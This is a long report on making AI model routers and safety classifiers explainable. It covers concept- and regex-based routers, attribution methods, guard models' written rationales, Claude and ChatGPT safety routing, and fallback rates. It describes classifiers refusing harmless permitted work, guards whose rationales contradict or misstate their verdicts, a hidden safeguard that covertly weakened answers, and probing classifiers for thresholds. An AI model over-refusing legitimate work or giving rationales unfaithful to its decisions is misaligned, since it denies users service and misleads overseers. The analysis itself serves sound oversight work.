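The logging duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties will apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was due to apply from August 2, 2026, under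 the Act's original timetable. Since it covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems, it is unclear how much people can use it before the postponed rules apply.

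## Routers built to record their reasons

A record of reasons has to contain more than a score. Some developers build routers that decide from readable inputs and log those inputs. Others leave the router unchanged and generate an explanation afterwards. Either way, the explanation should be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output, not just something plausible. Developers can test this with a rerun like the engineer's in the previous section, this time changing the stated reason.

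### Routing by concepts

Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Routesplain*, built a cost router for software questions that bases every decision on a list of concepts. It works in two stages:

1. An embedding model turns the query into numbers, and a small neural network converts these into concepts: the task, the subject area, the software libraries, the programming language, the natural language and three measures of complexity.
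2. Another small network receives only the concepts and estimates how suitable each available model is. The router picks the model with the highest estimate.

The record of a decision might therefore list "code repair, Rust, cryptography, complexity 0.7" beside the chosen model. The second network never receives the text, so its choice must depend on something in that list. The team also trained the two networks separately. In joint training, the first network could have learned to encode other information about the query in its concept scores, which would then no longer mean what their names suggest.

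In the test, routers chose among 16 models for 38,685 questions from eight tasks, such as completing code, repairing it and predicting a program's output. With a light penalty on cost, Routesplain was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1 alone and 39% cheaper. It also beat two black-box routers and roughly matched a third, a plain neural network that maps the embedding directly to the models.

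To find out which concepts caused mistakes, Štorek and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one group at a time. True complexity labels raised accuracy from 62.27% to 66.32%. True labels for the other groups made almost no difference, although the first network was often wrong about libraries.

The 4.05 points are an upper limit that no real classifier is likely to reach. The team defines complexity as the share of models that failed on a question, measured separately for reasoning models, for other models and for all 16. The true labels therefore contain results from the models the router has to choose between. If every reasoning model failed on a question and half of the others succeeded, the labels would show which group to avoid before any model had answered.

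This definition also makes complexity a poor explanation of a routing decision. "The router chose a strong model because it predicted that most models would fail" is faithful, but it doesn't identify what made the question difficult. Yet complexity matters most for saving money. With a heavy cost penalty, removing it reduced accuracy by 5.55 points, more than removing any other group of concepts.

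The programming language is a better reason. The team tested its effect by generating 1,000 artificial concept lists for each of five pairs of languages and changing only the language in each list. On average, this raised the probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language by 37 percentage points. Switching to PHP, for instance, moved the choice towards Meta's Llama models, which solved over 93% of the PHP problems.

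This experiment changed the concept lists but not the queries, so it tested only the second stage. How the first network turns text into concepts remains opaque. If it labels a question "cryptography" because of one misleading word, the record will correctly show the concept used for routing, but that concept will misdescribe the question. An operator who reads both the question and the record can correct the concept and rerun the decision without any retraining.

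The second stage is also a neural network, so it isn't fully readable either. The record lists every concept that could have mattered but doesn't identify the decisive ones. Finding those requires rerunning the decision with one concept changed at a time, which takes almost no time because the router processes nearly 3,900 embedded queries in under 10 milliseconds.

Safety routers can replace the second network with written rules. In *PL-Guard* (2026), one rule marks a response as unsafe if the request seeks physical or chemical harm and the response gives usable instructions. Another marks a refusal as excessive if the request was harmless and educational. Anyone can trace a verdict back to the conditions that produced it. But the rules don't determine whether the nurse's question about morphine counts as a request for harm, which is the point she would dispute.

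### Scoring by skills

Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, describe Topaz, a router whose final calculation a developer can repeat by hand. It serves software that splits a job into subtasks and sends each to a model:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, reads a description of each of ten benchmarks and divides a weight of 1 among eight skills. A mathematics competition gets 0.70 for mathematics and 0.30 for logic.
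2. Topaz combines these weights with public benchmark results to give each model a capability score for every skill.
3. The same language model divides a weight of 1 among the skills that a subtask needs. It also rates the subtask's complexity and how much quality matters, a rating that the developer can change.
4. Topaz calculates how well each model matches the subtask, subtracts a cost penalty and picks the highest total.

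The match score is

$$\text{Match} = \sum_{s} \min\!\left(1, \frac{C_s}{k\,R_s}\right) R_s$$

where $C_s$ is the model's capability in skill $s$, $R_s$ is the weight of that skill in the subtask and $k$ is the complexity. Capability beyond what the subtask needs earns nothing. The final score is

$$q\,(1-c)\,\text{Match} \;-\; c\,(1-q)\,\text{Cost}$$

where $q$ is the importance of quality and $c$ is the user's sensitivity to cost. Topaz never lets $1-c$ or $1-q$ fall below 0.01, so neither quality nor cost drops out entirely when the other has top priority.

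The paper's example is a customer-support system with six subtasks. For the hardest, technical diagnosis, $k$ is 0.95 and $q$ is 1. With $c$ at 0.5, the final score is half the match minus 0.005 times the cost penalty. The two leading candidates compare as follows (the skill rows are calculated from the published profiles):

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (weight 0.40) | 0.203 | 0.208 |
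| Tool use (0.30) | 0.208 | 0.201 |
| Summarisation (0.20) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Instruction following (0.10) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| **Match** | 0.711 | 0.709 |
| **Cost penalty** | 1.000 | 0.144 |
| **Final score** | 0.351 | 0.354 |

Claude matches the task slightly better, but Topaz picks Gemini because it is cheaper. Topaz's explanation log records the match scores, cost penalties, final scores and user settings, so a developer can see that the choice was nearly a tie. These numbers accurately explain the choice because Topaz compared them to make it.

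The text explanations are less reliable. A language model writes them from the log, and its prompt forbids formulas and raw numbers, so they omit the near tie. According to the explanation for this setting, Gemini "offered the strongest alignment with critical skills" on tasks like technical diagnosis, although Claude's logged match was higher. The explanation also mentions Gemini's better value.

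The explanation is more clearly wrong in the setting where cost doesn't matter and Claude is selected. The reason given is Claude's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities", but in Topaz's own profiles Claude is superior only in tool use and has the lowest logic score of the three leading models (0.966, against 0.988 for Gemini). Okamoto and colleagues argue that the explanations reflect the real decision logic because they come from real scores. However, the log as they describe it contains only each model's total match, not its score on each skill, so the language model may have had no data on which skills led to the choice.

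The match also depends on a factor that does not appear in the explanations. The team multiplied all capability scores by 0.2, a value they chose by hand, because otherwise most models would have matched most tasks perfectly. Without this factor, all five models would match technical diagnosis perfectly, and Topaz would pick the cheapest, Mistral Small 3.1. A developer can learn from the log that Gemini was cheaper than Claude, but to understand why Topaz did not pick Mistral, they also need to know about the 0.2 factor.

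A language model judges what each skill weight should be and writes a one-sentence reason for it, but the paper doesn't check these reasons or compare the weights with an expert's. The paper includes no user study, so it can't show that developers understand decisions better with Topaz. It also doesn't measure how well the chosen models performed their tasks.

### Counting patterns in the text

*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RegexRoute, a router that avoids the opaque step from text to features. It uses 128 features based on regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The pattern `\d`, for example, matches any digit, so "Add 17 and 8." has a digit count of 3. Other patterns count capitalised words, commas, brackets or mathematical symbols. A set of 100 to 300 decision trees then predicts each model's score from these counts.

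The team used neural networks only to find the patterns. They took 16,384 features from inside a small language model, grouped them into 128 families and had Claude Opus 5 write a pattern for each family whose count rose and fell with the family's activity. The patterns follow the families only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.47 on new documents, so a family's description does not reliably indicate what its pattern measures.

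RegexRoute averaged 76.43% accuracy across four benchmarks, compared with 76.41% for the best of ten neural text encoders. It took about 2 milliseconds per query on a CPU, while a small neural encoder took about 20 milliseconds on a GPU.

A reader can recompute the 128 counts from the query but can't follow an average over hundreds of trees. A single tree with at most 128 endpoints is much easier to read, and its log could contain the entire path to a decision, such as "more than 12 digits, fewer than 3 commas, therefore model B". The team also tested this version, which had an accuracy of 75.17%.

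The feature list also contains duplicates. Three features count digits using the same pattern, and five count capitalised words using another pattern. The trees can use any of the copies, so a ranking of features may spread the importance of digits across three entries and make digits look less important than they are.

Even a perfectly faithful reason of this kind can depend on how a question is worded rather than what it means. For example, "Add seventeen and eight" means the same as "Add 17 and 8" but has a digit count of zero. The patterns are useful partly because they help identify which dataset a question came from, even though the team had removed each dataset's standard wording. The router may therefore have partly learned that model Y does well on questions that look like those in dataset X, which may not hold for real users' questions. The neural encoders separate the datasets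 about as well or worse, so this problem isn't specific to readable features.

LLMRank (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) also extracts readable features, including the type of task, the knowledge required and the likely difficulty. But its ranking network also receives an embedding of the text. A record of the features is therefore incomplete, because the decisive information may have come through the embedding. Routesplain's design prevents information from bypassing the readable features in this way.

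Agrawal and Gupta claim that their feature attributions explain routing decisions, but they don't show any attributions. Their one example is a biology question that LLMRank sent to the Mixtral model, presented with the features and a sentence explaining that the question requires knowledge of cell biology. The network they describe outputs only a predicted utility for each model, and they don't explain who or what wrote the sentence.

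### Attributing a score to words

Many classifiers have no concepts or patterns to log, so operators have to estimate afterwards which parts of a request raised the score. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many altered copies of a request, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weight of each word then serves as its contribution. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players:

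$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the score when neutral substitutes replace every word not in $S$. The formula averages a word's effect on the score over every order in which the words could be added.

Suppose an engineer applies this to two words in the nurse's request, "maximum" and "morphine", with these invented scores:

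| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| maximum dose of morphine | 0.90 |
| usual dose of morphine | 0.42 |
| maximum dose of paracetamol | 0.30 |
| usual dose of paracetamol | 0.10 |

"Maximum" adds 0.48 to the score when "morphine" is present and 0.20 when it isn't, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.34. "Morphine" adds 0.60 when "maximum" is present and 0.32 when it isn't, so its value is 0.46. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so a log could list them as a complete breakdown of that difference.

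But that breakdown is easy to misread. Without "maximum", the request would have scored 0.42, not the 0.56 that a reader would get by subtracting 0.34 from 0.90. Replacing either "morphine" or "maximum" would have brought the score below the threshold of 0.80, although the breakdown makes "morphine" look more important. The values also depend on the substitutes, so using a different drug in place of paracetamol would change both. The number of versions doubles with every extra word, so the software usually has to estimate the values from a sample.

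The developers of readable routers have other objections to attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Štorek and colleagues point out that these methods don't let an operator correct a concept and rerun the decision. Okamoto and colleagues argue that applying them to a router exposes thresholds and decision boundaries but not whether a model suits a task. Attribution is still a quick way to find the words worth changing in a rerun.

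### Reasons in the classifier's own words

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that came out in 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model that classifies content under a given policy. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, the model receives the policy as an instruction, separately from the conversation it judges. An operator can therefore change the rules without retraining the model.

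A written rationale gives an apparent reason for the verdict, which a score does not. For the nurse, the guard might write that she asked for the upper dose limit of an opioid and that the policy restricts information about lethal doses. But the guard generates both the rationale and the verdict as text, and nothing guarantees that one determines the other.

A guard's rationale sometimes contradicts its verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that some guards identified a harm in their reasoning and then labelled the text safe, while others gave a harmless reading and then labelled the text unsafe. The team checks separately whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the rationale. Guards were less accurate on cases that scored low on these checks. A log that keeps both the rationale and the verdict at least lets an operator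 find such contradictions.

A rationale can support the verdict and still be unfaithful. For example, a guard that restricts every question containing the word "morphine" could write a sensible paragraph about overdoses each time, even though the word alone triggered the restriction.

Current training methods mostly reward agreement between the rationale and the verdict. For ConsisGuard, a teacher model was given the text and its correct verdict, then wrote a rationale, so the training examples justify an answer the model had already been given. The team kept only the rationales that passed both checks. *AdaGuard* (2026) likewise uses one model to write the reasoning and another to check whether the verdict follows logically from it.

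The ConsisGuard team recognises that a model could learn to write plausible rationales while reaching its verdicts through partly separate internal processes. They therefore find the network components that matter most for the rationale and for the verdict, and train the model to preserve the relationship between those components found in consistent examples. The resulting guard made fewer contradictory decisions, and its average F1 on users' prompts was 81.6%, compared with 80.8% for GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that also writes rationales. These results do not establish that the rationale caused the verdict.

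A more direct test would be to replace the guard's rationale with one that argues the opposite and have the guard continue to a verdict. If the verdict stayed the same, the rationale didn't determine it. An engineer could also look for an irrelevant change that reverses the verdict, such as typing the request in capitals, and check whether the new rationale mentions the change. Štorek and colleagues cite three studies that found the written reasoning of language models unfaithful. Those studies looked at language models in general and didn't measure guards, so they only give reason to suspect that guards' rationales are unfaithful too.

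Readable reasoning doesn't seem necessary for accuracy either. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard that does its intermediate steps in internal activations instead of words. At three model sizes, its mean F1 was 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than GuardReasoner's, and it used 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens. This gives developers a reason to drop written rationales, though it doesn't prove that GuardReasoner's are unfaithful.

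A rationale also doesn't make the verdict stable. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions for robots, such as turning on a stove where a cat likes to sit. The scores clustered so close to 1 that the threshold was within 0.00000001 of 1, and some verdicts changed from one run to the next. The researchers ran the guard three times and took the majority verdict. A router that runs the guard once would log one verdict and its rationale, even if the next run would have produced the opposite verdict.

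### The price in accuracy

Developers of readable routers often claim that they lose no accuracy. These are the closest comparisons:

| Router | Readable version | Best black-box version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routesplain, no cost penalty | 62.27% | 63.46% | -1.19 points |
| RegexRoute, many trees | 76.43% | 76.41% | +0.02 points |
| RegexRoute, one tree | 75.17% | 76.41% | -1.24 points |

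Štorek and colleagues state in their summary that Routesplain equals or surpasses every black-box router, but their detailed results are more mixed. They compared it with the plain neural network at 20 levels of cost penalty. The plain network was significantly better at three levels, all with a low penalty or none, and Routesplain was significantly better at one. With 20 comparisons, about one significant difference would be likely by chance. The team trained each router only five times per level, so they could also have missed small differences. The fairest reading is that Routesplain loses about one point when accuracy matters most and shows no clear loss when cost matters more.

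RegexRoute matches the black-box routers only when it uses hundreds of trees. Always using the best single model on each benchmark scores 73.50%, and the full router improves on that by only 2.93 points. The single-tree version, which a person can read from start to finish, scores 1.26 points below the full router, so it loses about two-fifths of that gain.

LLMRank's results don't show how its readable features affect quality. LLMRank's average quality was 0.843, compared with 0.812 for the best single model, GPT-4, and about 0.816 for two black-box routers. However, Agrawal and Gupta took the black-box results from another paper that may have used different test questions, and they report no results for their own network without the readable features.

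Readable cost routers may do so well partly because a deeper reading of the query helps very little. Lu and colleagues tested text encoders from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and routing accuracy stayed between 76.31% and 76.52%. This suggests that routers using simple features sacrifice little accuracy.

That may not be true outside benchmarks. Štorek and colleagues took most of their concept labels from benchmark metadata, which ordinary requests don't have, and they acknowledge that their list of concepts may miss subtler properties of a query. They also have to retrain the router whenever the available models or prices change, though this takes only about a minute.

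The results are even harder to apply to safety routers, since none of the accuracy comparisons involved harmful requests. Whether a question about poison is dangerous depends on its meaning and context, and attackers deliberately change the wording. A concept missing from a cost router's list may lead the operator to pay too much for an answer, but one missing from a safety router's list could let a harmful request through, even if the record accurately lists every concept the router considered.

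## What users and customers are told when a safety router acts

The records in the previous sections are for operators. The person whose request a safety router diverts usually sees much less. When a router sends the nurse's question about morphine to a restricted model, the company could tell her up to four things:

- *The switch:* a different model answered.
- *The category:* the classifier flagged the question under "self-harm".
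- *The reason:* she asked for a maximum dose.
- *The score:* 0.90.

A company can disclose any of these without the others. The switch to a restricted model matters even to people with no interest in classifiers, because a user who doesn't know about it may assume the restricted model's answer is the best the usual model can do.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both reroute some requests for safety reasons. Claude's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model, discloses the most:

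| | Switch | Category | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (autumn 2025) | only if the user asks which model is active | no | no | no |
| Claude's apps | a notice, plus a label naming the model | not in the notice as documented | no | no |
| Claude's API | yes | usually | one generic sentence | no |

### ChatGPT's safety routing

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It would do this with the router ChatGPT already used to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The announcement gave users this general reason for the policy but did not mention telling them when it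 applied.

Later that month, users noticed the switches and complained. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* cites a technical review that found even harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model. Questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch. Some critics found this patronising and wanted OpenAI to be more open about when and why it switched models.

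Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a reply that OpenAI was testing the routing on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. He said that the router decides message by message, that a switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The software developer Willison (2025) reposted the statement on September 28.

Asking which model is responding only helps users who already suspect a switch, and the answer may be about the wrong message. If the router handles each message separately, it also routes the question "Which model are you?" Because that question isn't emotional, it could well go to the default model, which would correctly identify itself even though a different model wrote the reply that made the user suspicious.

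According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), by October 2025 the company had changed the router to send these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. The document doesn't mention a notice, a category or a score. The routing may have changed since then.

### What Claude returns

Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. If they flag a request in Claude's apps, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series answers instead. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and she can edit her message or send it to the weaker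 model.

In the API, no other model takes over unless the customer has set this up. The customer's software receives a refusal instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the current documentation, gives this example:

| Field | Value in the example | What it tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| model | claude-fable-5 | which model declined |
| content | empty | there is no answer |
| stop_reason | refusal | the request was declined |
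| category | cyber | the policy area |
| explanation | "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." | the policy area again, as a sentence |
| usage | 412 input tokens, 0 output tokens | the length of the request and answer |

There is no field for a score or a threshold. The category has five possible values: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" for help with building competing AI models, "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" for everything else in the usage policy. The category and the explanation can both be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value. When both are empty, the customer learns only that the request was declined.

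The explanation in the example gives the reason Fable 5 declines requests of this kind, but not the reason the classifier put the user's request in that group. Much ordinary security work could enable harm, and according to the documentation, harmless work can trigger the category.

The category is more useful than the sentence because a customer can act on it. It determines which fallback model Anthropic recommends, if any. It also determines whether customers pay for a refusal that arrives before any output. They pay if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", but not if it is "cyber" or "general_harms". The category also helps a professional work out which verification programme to apply to, since Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

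Customers can also ask the API to retry a declined request on another model automatically. The response then contains the answer, the name of the model that wrote it and a marker, called a fallback block, at the point where one model replaced the other. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) includes a sample showing that when Fable 5 came out, this marker held only the names of the two models. A customer whose request succeeded on the second model therefore didn't learn why the first had declined it. If the answer arrived word by word and the classifier had acted before the first word, the stream contained no marker. Anthropic has since fixed both problems, and the marker now includes the category but not the explanation.

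### Switches that are hard to trace

Some switched answers still have no marker. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API can send later messages straight to the model that took over. Anthropic includes a marker only when a model has refused the message, so these later answers don't have one. If the classifier flags the second of 20 messages, Opus may write the remaining 19 answers, but only one of them carries a marker and a category. Fable 5 never receives the other 18 messages, so readers can't tell from the record whether its classifiers would have flagged them.

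Customers can check the response for the name of the model that wrote it and the usage record for every attempt, including those by a fallback model. Bricken and colleagues call the usage record the reliable check and warn that statistics based on the model a customer *requested* will be wrong after any fallback. Refusals are easy to miss because the API returns them with the status code for success, so a monitoring system that counts errors would not include them.

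A user may not have written the text that caused the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files, web search results and content from connected services. For example, if someone asks Claude to summarise her unread email, a newsletter about malware might trigger the cyber classifier. The documented refusal has no field that shows where the flagged text is, so she could rewrite her own message several times without removing the cause. Anthropic tells users that editing the previous message often helps, but this is less useful in her case.

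A safety router's decision may sometimes depend on something other than the text of the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things the company is using to reduce false positives. Two customers could therefore send identical requests and get different results, with nothing in either response to explain the difference.

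When Anthropic updates a classifier, the same question can be handled differently on different platforms. Anthropic released a new biology classifier in its own apps and API on August 6, 2026, and planned to bring it to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. In the meantime, a question about a blood test could have gone through on one platform and triggered a fallback on another. A customer comparing the two responses would have found no classifier version in the documented response fields.

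### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that disclosed none of the four things. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description of it in the original system card, the 319-page document Anthropic published with the model. For requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user, rather than fall back to another model. The methods included changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

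This went further than ChatGPT's unannounced switches. A ChatGPT user could at least ask which model was active. Asking would not have revealed the weakening here, because Fable 5 did write the answer, and the user had no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests or more. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share. Everyone else who used Fable 5 for machine learning also had a new reason to distrust a bad answer.

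*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged API requests would also return a reason. In the current API, that reason consists of the "frontier_llm" category and the generic explanation.

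Press accounts disagree about which safeguard had been hidden. WinBuzzer (2026) says it was the one against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but the original system card lists distillation among the areas where users would see the intervention. The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), confirms in its list of changes that the company replaced the safeguard for frontier AI development.

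Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining why the company originally chose an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said that an invisible one can have a narrower target, so the company could release it quickly and with very few false positives. Anthropic also called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

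Visibility can therefore have a downside for harmless users, and Anthropic did warn Goldman that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers. But outsiders could hardly have checked the claim that the invisible version had "very few false positives". Companies learn about false positives partly from complaints, and users can't complain about flags they don't know about.

### How often requests fall back

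Published rates for Fable 5 range from under 5% to over 20%, mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | sessions | average across users at launch |
| about 8% | benchmark tasks | ten tests by the company Artificial Analysis |
| 20.9% | attempts at long coding tasks | the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| about 85% | reduction in biology fallbacks | the August 2026 update |

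The first figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement. A session can be one question or hundreds of requests, as Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out. If a classifier flags each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a chat of five messages has a 0.5% chance of a fallback, but an automated coding job with 200 requests has an 18% chance. If nine out of ten sessions were chats and the rest were such jobs, the average would be 2.3%, far from the rate for either group. Real flags aren't independent, because someone who analyses malware will trigger many and most people will trigger none. The same number of flags is therefore concentrated in fewer sessions.

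Fallback rates also vary by subject, which the average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that most of the fallbacks on Artificial Analysis's tests were on science questions, and that another evaluator, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The figure "under 5% of sessions" could therefore lead a biologist to expect far too few fallbacks and a novelist to expect too many.

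The Terminal-Bench result gives some idea of how much a switch lowers performance. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on these coding tasks and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5, which handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of attempts, scored 84.3%. Without the safeguards it would presumably have scored about the same as Mythos 5, so the fallbacks probably lowered its score by between 3 and 4 points.

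None of these figures is a false-positive rate, since they count justified fallbacks as well as mistakes. The launch figure is also out of date, because Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the classifiers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a stricter cyber classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around the old one. The new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

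The biology classifier, by contrast, became more permissive. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. The nurse's question about a maximum dose could get through or fall back, since it is both clinical and about toxicity.

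The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so it can't be subtracted from the 5%. If biology caused half of all fallbacks, the total would fall by 42.5%, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include biology's share. Readers also can't tell from the 85% how many of the remaining biology fallbacks are mistakes.

### Should users see the score?

The best argument for disclosing the score is that users can't otherwise tell a borderline case from a clear one. This matters more for Claude than for most systems because Anthropic deliberately flags many requests it considers probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A student debugging a login form and a criminal assembling an attack could receive the same category and the same message. The student may conclude that the company suspects her of something,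 whereas if she knew her request was borderline, she might report a mistake or add context.

Business customers have a similar problem on a larger scale. A company with 1,000 refusals a week can sort them by category, but it can't pick out the borderline ones for a person to check first.

The main argument against disclosure is security. A returned score, or even a rough label such as "borderline", helps people who probe the classifier, because they can see whether a change has brought them closer to the threshold. A score can also be used as evidence against the company or the user, as logged moderation scores already have been in lawsuits.

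It may also be unclear which score to return. Claude Opus 5, a later model, uses two cybersecurity checks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe checks every request, and a second model judges the ones the probe flags. A probe score of 0.95 would explain why a request went to the second model, but that model made the decision.

The score might also fail to separate borderline cases from clear ones, which is the reason for showing it to users. The calibration studies found that open guard models sometimes flag harmless requests with very high confidence. If Claude's classifiers do the same, a user could be told that a harmless request was a clear violation, which would be worse than being told nothing. The refusal documentation contains no calibration figures that would settle whether they do.

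Suppose the nurse did receive a score, either 0.81 or 0.99, along with the threshold of 0.80. She could not work out from either score how to reword her question. (On similar grounds, American credit law does not accept a failed score as a sufficient reason for denying credit.) To decide whether to trust the answer, she needs to know which model wrote it. The score would mainly help her decide whether to complain, since 0.81 suggests the decision was close, but only if the classifier is calibrated for questions like hers.

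Knowing whether the problem is in her message, a file or a search result would probably help her more than a score. So would a list of common causes, which Anthropic already provides for "reasoning_extraction". A developer who gets that refusal can use the list to find and remove a "reasoning" field in her output format or an instruction to write out private notes, neither of which a score would identify.

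Users would also benefit from knowing how often refusals in each category are mistaken. If 40% of "cyber" refusals blocked harmless requests, a user who received one would have little reason to feel accused. Anthropic evidently measures something like this, because it charges for early refusals only in categories where it finds few false positives. But its billing rules list only those categories, not the rates.

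## Experiments on people who are shown confidence scores

In a typical experiment, a participant sees an AI's answer to a question along with a confidence score, then decides whether to follow the answer. Researchers have run these experiments with rain forecasts, loans, breast scans, logic puzzles and trivia. The AI in these experiments advises a person and doesn't route anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about routers.

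### Trust, reliance and accuracy

A displayed score can affect three outcomes that studies often merge. Trust is how much people say they trust the system, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these outcomes, lists trust ratings separately from behavioural measures such as over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

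Reliance and accuracy are connected by a simple formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} = a\,F + (1-a)\,R$$

Here $a$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, $F$ is how often the person accepts a right answer, and $R$ is how often she reaches the right answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who follows every answer has $F = 1$ and $R = 0$, so she is as accurate as the AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and she corrects 30% of its errors, which adds 6 percentage points to her accuracy. She will do worse than the AI alone if she rejects more than 7.5% of its right answers.

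People who trust an AI more can become more accurate without their judgement improving. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, raise this objection to an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Anything that made participants follow the AI more often was bound to raise their accuracy, and they did follow it more often, even when it was wrong.

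### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose a task on which people could do about as well as the model. Their 72 online participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Some participants saw a score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Some had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction, and some were given the person's marital status, which the model did not have. The team checked that the scores were well calibrated.

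The scores helped participants trust the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, even when they couldn't see its prediction. But the scores alone did not make the final decisions more accurate. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions did not noticeably change when people trusted the model. The first experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly that a person can improve on the model only if she has knowledge it lacks, which would explain the result.

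In an invented example, a model assesses 100 loan applications and gets 78 right. Two loan officers, Ana and Ben, would each get 70 right on their own. Both follow the model whenever its confidence score is above 0.8 and judge the other cases themselves.

| | Cases | Model right | Ana right alone | Ben right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.8 | 60 | 54 | 40 | 50 |
| Score of 0.8 or below | 40 | 24 | 30 | 20 |
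| All | 100 | 78 | 70 | 70 |

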